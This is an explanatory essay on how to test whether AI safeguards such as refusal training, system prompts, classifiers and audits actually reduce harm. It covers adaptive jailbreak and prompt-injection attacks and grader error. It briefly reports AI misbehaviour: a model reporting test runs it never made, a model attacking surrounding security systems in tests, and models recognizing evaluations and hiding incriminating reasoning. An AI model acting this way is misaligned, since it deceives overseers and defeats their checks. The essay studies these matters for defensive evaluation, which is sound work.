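# How to tell whether an AI safety measure works or only looks protective

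## AI safeguards and what it means for one to work

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI model from causing harm or helping a person cause it. Most of these models are large language models, such as Claude and ChatGPT, which answer written requests and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer. The harms range from helping someone make a weapon or break into a company's network to giving bad advice to someone in distress. Some safeguards are part of the model's training, some are text that the developer adds to every request, and some are separate software that monitors the model's inputs and outputs. Developers tend to combine safeguards so that if one fails, another may still prevent the harm. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this defence-in-depth.

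A safeguard works only to the extent that less harm occurs because of it. Nearly all safeguards visibly do something. A filter blocks messages, a trained model declines requests, and an audit produces a list of findings. This activity is easy to mistake for protection. Testing safeguards is difficult mostly because nobody can directly observe how much harm would have occurred without them.

### Four kinds of safeguard

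Refusal training happens before anyone uses the model. The model answers many requests, people or other models rate the answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that were rated well. (With human raters, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.) If the raters reward refusals of requests for malware, the model itself learns to refuse such requests, whatever product it is used in. The usual way around this is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help that its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of the safety work on GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's jailbreak tests on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

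A system prompt comes in later, when a request is made. It is a block of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's text, and the model processes both together. Developers use it to fit the model to a product and to tell it how to handle sensitive subjects there. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model the company released in September 2026, shows how much this can matter. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas, one message at a time, and measured the share of answers that did not further the harm. That share was 94.67% with no system prompt and 99.53% with the prompt from claude.ai, the company's consumer site. Harmful answers fell from about one in 19 to about one in 200 with the same underlying model, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from zero to 0.34%.

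A classifier, or guard model, is a separate model or detector that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The one that guards Fable 5.1 against use in cyberattacks has two stages. A small detector screens all traffic by looking at the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. Anything it flags as related to cybersecurity goes to a second language model, and the two results together determine whether to block it. After a block, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable on most interfaces. Classifiers cover a narrower range of requests than refusal training does. In Anthropic's published list for the earlier Fable 5, the cyber classifiers block ransomware and the writing of exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), but not ordinary fraud or cheating at video games. Anthropic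 also deliberately widened what they block to include a margin of requests that are probably harmless.

An interpretability audit examines a model's internal workings, usually before release, rather than acting on individual requests. It looks for hidden goals, knowledge or faults that the model's answers do not reveal. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic used a tool that turns internal activations into short English descriptions, and had an AI investigator search transcripts for places where the descriptions differed from what the model said. In one of them, an early version of the model reported the outcome of test runs it had never made, and the tool described its internal state at that point as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". Anthropic did not regard any of the findings as a sign of serious misalignment, meaning aims at odds with what its developers intended. Such tools matter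 more as a model's written reasoning becomes less revealing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning. An audit reduces harm only if someone retrains the model, adds a safeguard or holds back the release in response to the findings.

### Counterfactual effect

A nightclub has a doorman at the front and an unlocked door at the side. Each night the doorman turns away twenty people and writes each one down, and all twenty walk round the building and go in. He is visibly busy and his log is accurate, but just as many unwelcome guests get in as would without him.

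The quantity missing from his log is the counterfactual effect: the difference between the harm that occurs with a safeguard and the harm that would have occurred without it. In symbols,

effect = H(without) − H(with),

where H is the amount of harm across the same people, requests and period. For the doorman the two terms are equal and the effect is zero, however long the log.

On any given night, a door either has a doorman or doesn't, so the other outcome has to be inferred from a comparison. This is easier with AI models because a developer can run the same model with and without a safeguard. Anthropic's figures with and without the system prompt are one such comparison. The company also keeps a "helpful-only" version of the model, without safeguards, to measure what the model could do without them. These comparisons measure the effect on answers in a test. Estimating the effect on harm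 in the world also requires knowing who sends such requests, what they would do with the answers and what else they could have used.

### How a safeguard can look better than it is

A safeguard can get credit for preventing harm when it made no difference. If a model is too weak to write a working exploit, its refusal to write one prevents nothing. A refusal also prevents nothing if the user can get the same thing elsewhere, because the harm happens anyway. Anthropic gives an example in a draft scheme for grading jailbreaks. Suppose a jailbreak leads a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If this had happened when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been rated severe. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour gives an attacker nothing new, and the rating drops to zero. A classifier that blocked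 this behaviour today would not prevent any harm.

Safeguards are often judged by counting refusals, which are easy to count, but this can miss harmful answers and penalize harmless ones. OpenAI's 91.5% is such a figure, and the other 8.5% could be anything from a full plan of attack to a useless answer. Without its system prompt, Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give practical detail close to it, and a refusal count would have scored many of those answers as safe. Anthropic deliberately graded strictly, though, and many of the answers it marked down also discouraged the user. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that many automatic graders treat anything other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the content is harmless, and that a model that refuses everything is trivially safe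 but useless.

Counts of blocks have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update meant to reduce false alarms. In the company's tests, it cut biology queries passed to a weaker model by about 85%. If the update removed only false alarms, the great majority of the earlier interventions did not protect anyone.

A safeguard can also look stronger than it is when it is tested only against old attacks. Testers usually measure resistance by the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the harmful result under a stated attack, number of tries and grader. The attack may be a jailbreak, in which the user works against the developer's wishes, or a prompt injection, in which an outsider turns the model against the user by planting instructions in material the model handles for the user, such as a web page or an e-mail. Either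 kind can be static, meaning fixed in advance regardless of the safeguard, or adaptive, meaning designed or searched for with that particular safeguard in mind. A low success rate against a static collection of known jailbreaks may mean only that the developer had seen them before.

A safeguard may be tested in a different setting from the one in which it is used. The 99.53% for Fable 5.1 applies to claude.ai. An outside company that builds on the bare model without a system prompt gets a figure closer to 94.67%, leaving classifiers aside. The gap was wider in long conversations about child safety, where the model behaved appropriately in 84% of them without the prompt and in all of them with it. Anthropic advises such companies to add their own safety instructions. In another test, models had a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried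 to in 56% of runs and Astra in none, but the cyber safeguards were off, and OpenAI warns that the figures do not describe normal use. Models can also sometimes tell a test from real use. During its audit, Fable 5.1 internally represented some conversations as evaluations without saying so, and good behaviour under those conditions is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

### The precedent in image recognition

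Researchers on image classifiers went through much of this years earlier. (An image classifier is a model that assigns a picture to a category, such as cat or truck; here it is the thing under attack and not the guard.) Their trouble was adversarial examples, pictures that someone has altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the model gets them wrong. Formally, for a picture x with correct label y, an adversarial example is a picture x′ such that

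‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y,

where f(x′) is the model's answer and ε caps the size of the change. A common cap was 8/256 of the brightness range for each pixel. As security problems go this one is very clean: success for the attacker is a wrong label, and the score of a defence is the accuracy that remains under the worst attack within the cap.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten methods for detecting pictures altered to fool an image classifier, and varied how much the attacker knew. One detector caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it. Once the attacker took the detector into account, every attack succeeded, with alterations only about 10% larger than those needed without a detector. Against fully informed attackers, five of the ten methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only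 on simple sets of pictures.

A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted and showed why so many had looked strong. The standard attack follows the gradient. It calculates which small change to each pixel would most increase the model's error, makes the change and repeats. Seven of the nine defences relied on spoiling this calculation, for instance by adding random changes to the picture. This left the model's errors in place but stopped the standard attack from finding them. The researchers replaced the spoiled calculation with an approximation and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other in part.

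In one of these cases, the defence had no counterfactual effect on its own and made the model less safe when combined with adversarial training, which means training the model on altered pictures with the right labels. The defence, thermometer encoding, rewrites the brightness of each pixel as a row of ones and zeros. A model with this defence kept 50% accuracy under the inventors' own attack but 0% under the new attack, no better than an ordinary model. The inventors also reported 80% accuracy for the defence combined with adversarial training. Under the new attack, that figure fell to 30%, while adversarial training alone kept about 50%. The combined model had trained against the inventors' weaker attack.

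Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that close to none of the new defences had faced an adaptive attack in 2017, but a third had in 2018 and nearly all had by 2020. They then broke thirteen recent defences using existing techniques, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of a model with no defence. Often the developers had tested their defence by reusing an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting it to the new design. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how often defences fail in general, and they did not call the ideas worthless. But it does show that a developer's own adaptive test can be done in good faith and still be far too weak.

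Some defences held up. Athalye and colleagues could not overturn the claims made for adversarial training, for example. But adversarial training scales poorly to larger models and reduces accuracy on ordinary images. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), no defence is yet scalable, provable and robust in practice all at once.

Language-model testing has repeated the pattern. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues report in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that most defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections have been tested only against a fixed list of old prompts or a generic attack not adapted to the defence. They broke twelve of these defences with adaptive attacks, and they consider the testing worse than that of image researchers a decade before. Part of the reason is that the problem has become harder. Rando and colleagues observe that there is no cap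 ε on what a user may write. There is also no correct label, so somebody has to judge whether an answer is harmful, and a developer who builds the grader's own test into the defence gets a perfect score by construction. Programs using little computation could find worst cases for image models better than any person, but skilled people still outdid programs at attacking language models when Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025, which made a thorough test slow and expensive. They also record more hopeful views, including the one Anthropic and OpenAI in effect rely on, that a stack of imperfect layers may be secure enough in practice.

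## Stating the claim and choosing the comparison

Nobody can test whether a model is "safer", or whether a stack of safeguards is "secure enough", until someone defines those terms. A testable claim specifies the harm, the attacker, the attacker's access to the model and level of effort, and the most harm that is acceptable. If the claim omits any of these, two testers can run sound tests on the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

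Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, write out such a claim for an imaginary developer. The developer claims that its assistant, with safeguards, does not push the risk of large-scale damage by one specified route above a threshold, T. This threshold is an amount of expected harm, such as deaths or financial losses per year. The attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who uses the model through the developer's own service, with identity checks and filters in place. An attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks.

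A result for this novice is weak evidence about a professional team that has stolen a copy of the model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access, in which the attacker sees everything inside the model, only the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, or only the finished text. They also give the attacker a large computing budget, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. Clymer and colleagues instead measure how many hours the attacker spends, because a novice who needs months to get past the safeguards may give up. Both choices are reasonable, but they support different claims. A defence that experts can break in a day fails Nasr and colleagues' test but might still stop most novices, at least until an expert publishes the method.

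### The AI Security Institute's five principles

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, turns this into a five-step procedure for developers. The procedure is based partly on the Institute's own tests of models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve. Most companies already have a usage policy, with rules such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks. The Institute suggests rewriting the rule as a requirement that safeguards prevent users from being able to use the model this way. If someone does carry out an attack with the model, the safeguards have failed the requirement, even though the ban still stands. The developer should also name the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions it makes.

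The next step is to list the safeguards. System safeguards stop people who have access to the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it, access safeguards keep attackers away from the model, and maintenance safeguards keep the others working over time. In the example from Clymer and colleagues, refusal training and classifiers would be system safeguards, identity checks and account bans would be access safeguards, and rewards for reporting jailbreaks would be maintenance safeguards. The list defines what "with safeguards" means in the test, and the safeguards tested may differ from the ones users will meet. Clymer and colleagues leave account bans out of their main test because a red team (people paid to attack the system as an adversary would) finds fewer jailbreaks if it keeps losing its accounts. A separate team measures how long it takes to get round a ban, and the developer adds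 that time to the main result.

The third step is to gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. The AI Security Institute accepts several kinds, including red-teaming, automated attacks and static tests on existing sets of harmful requests, and wants outsiders either to collect the evidence or to check it. These kinds of evidence differ greatly in strength, as the formula below shows. The developer then plans regular retests, since new jailbreaks can invalidate a result that was correct at release. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim, and shows its reasoning to outside reviewers. Clymer and colleagues set out this reasoning as a safety case, a structured argument that risk stays below a stated level.

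A requirement of this kind sets a maximum level of harm, and a model too weak to help an attacker would meet it without any safeguards. To show that the safeguards reduce harm, the tester also needs to know what the model would do without them. Clymer and colleagues address this by assuming that earlier tests have shown that the unprotected model would substantially help someone cause the harm.

### What to compare the model with

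At least five comparisons are in use, and they answer different questions.

| Compare the safeguarded model with | Question | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The same model with one safeguard off | What does this safeguard add? | Refusal training has no off switch |
| A helpful-only version | How much do all the safeguards hold back together? | No credit to any single safeguard |
| The previous model | Are users better protected after the upgrade? | Many other things changed too |
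| A rival's model | Could an attacker get the same help elsewhere? | The whole field may be getting worse |
| Web search without AI | Does the model make the harm easier at all? | Needs slow studies with people |

The cleanest way to find out what a safeguard does is to switch it off, which is easy with a system prompt or a classifier. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) reports that the model refused harmful requests far more often when the system prompt included the company's refusal policy. The other safeguards have to be the same in both runs, because a classifier may add little when a good system prompt is already in place. Refusal training is harder to isolate, since it changes the model itself. The nearest equivalent is to compare the trained model with a copy saved before that training, or with a helpful-only version. Clymer and colleagues also use the unprotected model for grading,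 scoring each answer the red team obtains from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model gives.

Developers often compare a new model with the one before it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* system card names GPT-5.3 Instant as the main baseline because there is no GPT-5.4 Instant. The comparison helps a customer decide whether to upgrade, but it can't show which change in the new model caused any difference between the two.

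Comparing a model with a rival's takes more care than it seems. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes baselines from other leading models and from people, but leaves open how much effort to spend on getting the best performance from each model. If testers work on their own model for weeks and on the rival's for an afternoon, the rival's model will look less capable than it is. Also, if every developer promises only to be no worse than the others, one careless release lowers the standard for all of them.

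The comparison with web search measures the additional or novel risk that a model introduces. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from the US standards agency NIST, calls this marginal risk. NIST warns that attackers may already have tools that serve them better than an AI model, and that controls on physical materials may matter more than anything the model's developer does. The result depends heavily on the people in the comparison group. The AI Security Institute lists the choices a tester has to make, including the participants' expertise, time limit, internet access and incentive to try hard.

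One further comparison costs nothing, and testers should always make it: a rule that involves no judgement at all. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, checked a benchmark called R-Judge, in which a model reads records of an AI agent's actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its headline score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records the model caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

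F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

On R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69. This is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models compared, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

### The effect once attackers respond

Suppose the tester has settled on the same model with and without one safeguard. There is still the matter of which attacks to use. A static test estimates

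Pr(harm | no safeguard, A0) − Pr(harm | safeguard, A0),

where Pr is a probability and A0 stands for the attacks people use when the safeguard doesn't exist. Once it does exist, people can change what they do. The effect in use is therefore

Pr(harm | no safeguard, A0) − Pr(harm | safeguard, A1),

where A1 stands for the attacks people choose with the safeguard in place. The first term keeps A0, because without the safeguard nobody has a reason to change.

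Suppose attacks on an unprotected model succeed 60% of the time. The developer adds a classifier and reruns the same attacks, and 2% succeed, so the static test shows an effect of 58 percentage points. After release, attackers learn what the classifier blocks and adjust their attacks, which then succeed 55% of the time. The effect in use is 60 − 55, or 5 points. The static test overstated the effect by 53 points because it used attacks that people would soon abandon.

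Real gaps can be even wider. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences against prompt injection that change how the prompt presents the user's task. A benchmark's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the team's own adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. These figures give only the second term, the success rate with the defence in place, under A0 and A1 respectively. Calculating the effect also requires the success rate on the same model with no defence. The effect can be negative, as it was when thermometer encoding made an adversarially trained image classifier easier to fool.

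Besides finding better jailbreaks, some attackers respond by giving up, which makes the effect larger, and others turn to different tools. Suppose, again with an invented number, that 12% of the attackers in the example would succeed with web search alone. Then no safeguard on the model can bring the total success rate below 12%, and the static test's 2% covers only harm done through the model.

Clymer and colleagues separate these quantities by estimating risk with no assistant, R(none), with the unprotected assistant, R(pre), and with the safeguarded assistant, R(post). The safeguards' effect is R(pre) − R(post). The risk that the release adds to the world, which they call uplift, is R(post) − R(none). (Their printed formula for R(none) uses the success curve of the unprotected assistant, evidently a misprint.) In the invented example, the safeguard removes 5 points and the release still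 adds 43. A developer could honestly publish either number, but the two would give readers very different impressions.

To estimate R(post), Clymer and colleagues treat the attackers' response as a delay. They assume that a novice sends the same requests in the same order as to an unprotected model, but loses time getting past the safeguards. If p(t) is the chance of success after time t, then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q),

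where r is the number of requests, Q is how many the novice gets through per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the extra time spent on evasion. Say that 100 requests would take ten days on the unprotected model and that evasion takes another twenty. A novice facing the safeguards is then as far along on day 30 as they would otherwise have been on day 10, and the safeguards prevent harm if the novice quits before getting there. Real attackers might instead drop the blocked requests and ask for something else. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose all of them so as to err on the side of overstating the risk.

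### When more than the safeguard has changed

Comparing two different models mixes the effect of the safeguard with the effects of all their other differences, a problem statisticians call confounding. GPT-6 Astra refused far more of OpenAI's jailbreak requests than its predecessor did, but a new model can also differ in its training data, its size and how well it recognizes the purpose of a disguised request. We can't tell from the two refusal rates how much of the increase came from better refusal training.

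Researchers have studied general capability, meaning broad knowledge and reasoning ability, more than any other confounder. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of ability into one capability score per model, giving more weight to the tests that best separated the models. It then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are the same, −1 if one reverses the other and around 0 if they are unrelated.

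Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognizes moral considerations, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. Both were higher than the average correlation among the capability tests themselves, which was 0.68. A developer could raise its score on such a safety benchmark just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues call presenting this as safety progress "safetywashing". Jailbreak benchmarks had correlations between −0.28 and −0.43, so more capable models did somewhat worse on them. On tests of knowledge useful for making weapons, where a high score means knowing less, the correlations were between −0.81 and −0.88.

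One of their cases shows exactly how a measure can be sound for one comparison and misleading for another. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better, and which splits into two parts:

E[(p_c − c)²] + E[p_c(1 − p_c)].

Here E is an average, c is the model's stated confidence and p_c is the share of its answers that are right at that confidence. The first term is the calibration error. The second term shrinks as p_c approaches 1, so a very accurate model gets a good Brier score almost regardless of its calibration. Across language models, Brier performance had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure based on the first term alone had a correlation of 0.20. The Brier score may still be a good way to compare two calibration methods on a single model.

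These correlations don't prove that capability caused the higher scores. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that accompanied the paper, pointed out that the more capable models also tended to come out later, when developers had more safety techniques to apply. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations are not causal and depend on which models are included, but defended them as a practical starting point.

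Later work makes the pattern look less stable. Wang and colleagues measured up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, using two knowledge tests to score capability. That score correlated at 0.60 with success on ordinary customer-service tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios and at 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When they expanded the set to 41 models, the two safety correlations moved to −0.16 and 0.34, though chance could explain the shift. Correlations from small sets of models are especially unreliable. Two safety benchmarks appeared to trade off across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across eighteen.

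A loss of capability can also make a model look less safe than it is. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) gave four small models extra training on harmless tasks, then compared their answers to 1,840 harmful questions with those of the unmodified originals. Some of the models had trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions and began answering the harmful questions with a single letter or word. An automatic grader marked many of these useless replies as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that these grades reflected lost ability rather than lost safety. They recommend choosing the training settings by how well the model does its intended task, so that the safety test covers versions somebody would use.

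### Whether capability itself brings safety

One could object that the source of an improvement doesn't matter to the people a model might harm. If a more capable model makes fewer dangerous mistakes, or recognizes more disguised harmful requests, less harm occurs whether the improvement came from a safeguard or a larger training run. Ren and colleagues accept part of this. They expect some safety problems to shrink as models improve, and advise safety researchers to work on the ones that won't.

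But they argue that general gains in capability don't make AI safer overall, because the improvements that make a model more truthful also make it more useful to someone building a weapon. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of chemistry, where the ability that makes a model a good tutor also makes it better at helping someone cause harm. Differences in capability also leave much about safety unexplained. In the results from Wang and colleagues, Amazon's Nova-Lite and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had nearly the same score on a hard science test, 42% and 40%, yet on a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks they scored 0.76 and 0.31, where 1 is safest. Developers' choices may explain much of such a gap, although this comparison does not establish that. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, also reports that training aimed at safe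 behaviour reduced vulnerability by more than general gains in capability would predict.

The objection does hold for the claim that a new model causes less harm than the old one. Someone making that claim can compare the two models whole, provided the comparison includes the harms that grow with capability. But testing whether a safeguard works requires holding the model fixed. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to such a norm once a benchmark becomes popular. Early work on distorted images used measures that corrected for a model's general ability, but later work gradually stopped using them. Ren and colleagues would prefer benchmarks designed to separate safety from capability. A developer can test a classifier or a system prompt without waiting for such benchmarks, by running its own model with and without the safeguard.

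## Measuring harm instead of refusals

Running a model with and without a safeguard produces two sets of responses, and the tester then has to work out how much harm each set would do. Most tests count something easier. The block rate is the share of harmful requests that a classifier stops, and the refusal rate is the share that the model itself declines. The harm rate is the share that end in an answer somebody could use to do damage. It depends on the other two and on how good the remaining answers are:

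harm rate = (1 − b)(1 − r)u,

where b is the share of requests blocked, r is the share of the rest that the model refuses, and u is the share of the remaining answers that would help an attacker.

Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests. A classifier blocks 60, the model refuses 20 of the other 40, and 5 of the 20 answers it gives would be useful to an attacker, so the harm rate is 5%. Training the model to refuse ten more requests looks like a large improvement, but it prevents no harm if those ten were among the 15 that got useless answers.

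Block rates can also be a poor guide to harm rates in real tests. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked a small open model with a known attack string. A detector of odd-looking text blocked none of these prompts, yet only 32% of the responses were harmful. A system prompt instructing the model to refuse can't block anything, but it reduced the harmful share to 13%.

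### Answers that comply without helping

The simplest grader searches each response for stock refusal phrases and counts everything else as a successful attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared this method with stricter ones, using eight attacks on three small open models. One attack, which relies on languages the models know poorly, had a success rate of 96.0% by phrase matching but 2.7% when graded on whether the answer was of any use. The researchers reviewed 50 of the responses from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

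The stricter criteria come from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They had tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate against GPT-4 and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. Their grader is a language model that decides whether a response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

score = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8,

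where r is now 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s is the rating for specificity and c the rating for convincingness. A refusal scores 0, and so does a response that complies but is as vague and unconvincing as possible.

To check the grader, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overstated harm by an average of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for StrongREJECT. Phrase matching also tended to reverse the human ranking of the attacks, with a correlation of −0.39 between the two rankings, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT.

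However, a grader can have a low average error and still misjudge harmful responses. OpenAI's moderation filter had an average error of 0.20 in this comparison, slightly better than several graders built on language models. But its error was 0.76 on the responses that people considered at least partly harmful. Its average error was low because it gave low scores to nearly everything and most of the responses were harmless. A tester should therefore check a grader separately on harmful and harmless responses.

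Another weakness of StrongREJECT is that it rates how convincing an answer is, so it can give a high score to wrong instructions that would fail if an attacker followed them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of safeguards for open models, rated correctness instead, giving the top rating to answers that would almost certainly lead to success if followed. That is closer to measuring harm, but the grader may not be able to judge correctness in specialist fields. Souly and colleagues also limited StrongREJECT to questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. This made grading easier and publication safer, but it means that a high score doesn't necessarily show any harm beyond what a web search would allow.

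### The jailbreak tax

Jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to a model whose developers had removed its safety training, so that any drop in the score had to come from lost ability. They also applied the jailbreaks to harmless exam questions put to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks best at overcoming refusals tended to damage the answers most.

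Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure this damage without having to judge whether a dangerous answer is correct. They trained or instructed models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then used jailbreaks to get the answers anyway. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

tax = (accuracy of the original model − accuracy of the jailbroken answers) / accuracy of the original model.

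The second term excludes refusals, so the tax measures only the quality of the answers the model gives. The tax varied widely between jailbreaks. One cut a Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics by up to 91%, which would take it from 94% correct to about 8%. Others that were similarly successful at overcoming refusals barely reduced accuracy. The refusal training didn't cause the large drop, since the researchers could reverse that training directly with little loss of accuracy.

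If jailbreaks always made models much less accurate, this "jailbreak tax" would act as an extra safeguard. Nikolić and colleagues gave some reason to hope so in 2025, when they found the tax about as high for the largest Llama 3.1 model as for the smallest. Results on newer models are less comforting. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced attackers, on Anthropic's models. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy on five science tests, but the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when allowed to think for as long as possible. Opus lost 2% under the strongest attack on Anthropic's classifiers.

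The two studies differ in their methods as well as their models. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking for the answer under each jailbreak and kept the best, as a determined attacker would. Nineteen of their jailbreaks used ciphers, which weaker models often failed to decode. Some tax remains even for strong models, particularly on questions that need long reasoning, and a version of Opus lost 40% in a preliminary experiment with a multi-step task. Still, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the tax in a safety case, and the evidence supports this advice. The value of u in the formula at the start of this section may be close to its value for a model with no safeguards.

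### How grading errors enter the result

Even a grader with the right criteria makes mistakes. Alotaibi and Ahmed used the StrongREJECT criteria to compare seven safeguards, and they checked their grader more thoroughly than most.

The researchers first sent the grader the same prompt more than once, at the setting that should minimize randomness. Across 6,474 pairs of calls, the score changed in 17.6% of pairs, and the label (harmful or not) changed in 4.7%. Two safeguards that led to identical responses could therefore have received different grades. So the researchers had the grader judge each distinct response five times and took the majority. That removes much of the random variation, but it can't correct an error that the grader makes every time.

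The grader, a language model with its own safety training, refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses. A script that looks for the label "harmful" would count these as harmless, but most were substantive answers, and a second grader from another developer labelled 167 of them harmful. Counting the responses the first grader refused to judge as harmless would have lowered measured attack success by 7 to 9 points for almost every safeguard.

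The exception was a guard model, which blocked nearly all of the attacks before they produced anything to grade. This matters because errors that affect one side of a comparison more than the other don't cancel out. With the refusals resolved, the strongest attack succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard and 3% with the guard model, a difference of 71 percentage points. Counting the refusals as harmless would have lowered the first figure to 66% and left the second at 3%, making the guard model seem to prevent less harm than it did.

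One of the researchers labelled 618 responses without seeing the automated graders' verdicts and judged 494 harmful, compared with the graders' 402. By the human labels, the graders caught 69% of the harmful responses, and 85% of the responses they flagged were harmful. These figures exaggerate the error over the whole experiment, because the sample deliberately included every response in the main experiment that the grader had refused to judge or on which its five judgments had split. One person's judgement is also a limited standard, although the annotator gave the same label to 93% of the responses relabelled later. Still, the annotator disagreed with the grader on 17 of 80 responses where its five judgments had been unanimous.

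In 2024, older graders mostly overstated harm. Here, a grader whose criteria were meant to correct that problem understated harm, at least on hard cases. A tester has to label a sample by hand to find out which way a grader errs.

### Which conclusions survive

Let p be the true harm rate, s the share of harmful responses that the grader catches, and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

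m = sp + f(1 − p).

If the grader is equally accurate with and without the safeguard, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by (s − f), where s is the share of harmful responses the grader catches and f is the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. Suppose a safeguard reduces the rate of harmful responses from 60% to 10%, and the grader has s = 80% and f = 5%. The measured rates are 50% and 12.5%, so the 50-point effect appears as 37.5 points, which is a quarter smaller but still obvious.

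Labeling errors this frequent can obscure small differences between safeguards, but not large ones. A mistake in one label in twenty cannot explain the guard model's drop in attack success rate from 74% to 3%, and substituting the human labels raised the rate by at most 6 points for any safeguard. Five of the other six safeguards had rates between 72% and 75%, which are too close to support a ranking.

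Rankings of attacks can change with the measure of success, even when the differences between attacks are large. The attack that Nguyen and colleagues found almost useless by the StrongREJECT criteria ranked first of eight by phrase matching and by a classifier trained on human preferences, which gave it a success rate of 62.7%. Another attack had a success rate of 0% by the same classifier and 37.3% by the StrongREJECT criteria. Because the classifier gave a higher rate than the criteria for one attack and a lower rate for the other, no fixed correction would make the two measures agree.

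Grader errors can also easily distort claims about the absolute level of harm. If p is zero, the formula gives m = f, so a perfect safeguard would still show a harm rate of 5% with the grader in the example. A developer that had promised to stay below 2% would appear to have failed. Missing harmful answers is more dangerous, because a grader that misses a third of them can make an unacceptable harm rate look acceptable. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* makes a more modest claim by grading systems relative to a reference set of other models. It also lists grader errors among its sources of uncertainty and warns that a good grade doesn't mean a system is free of risk.

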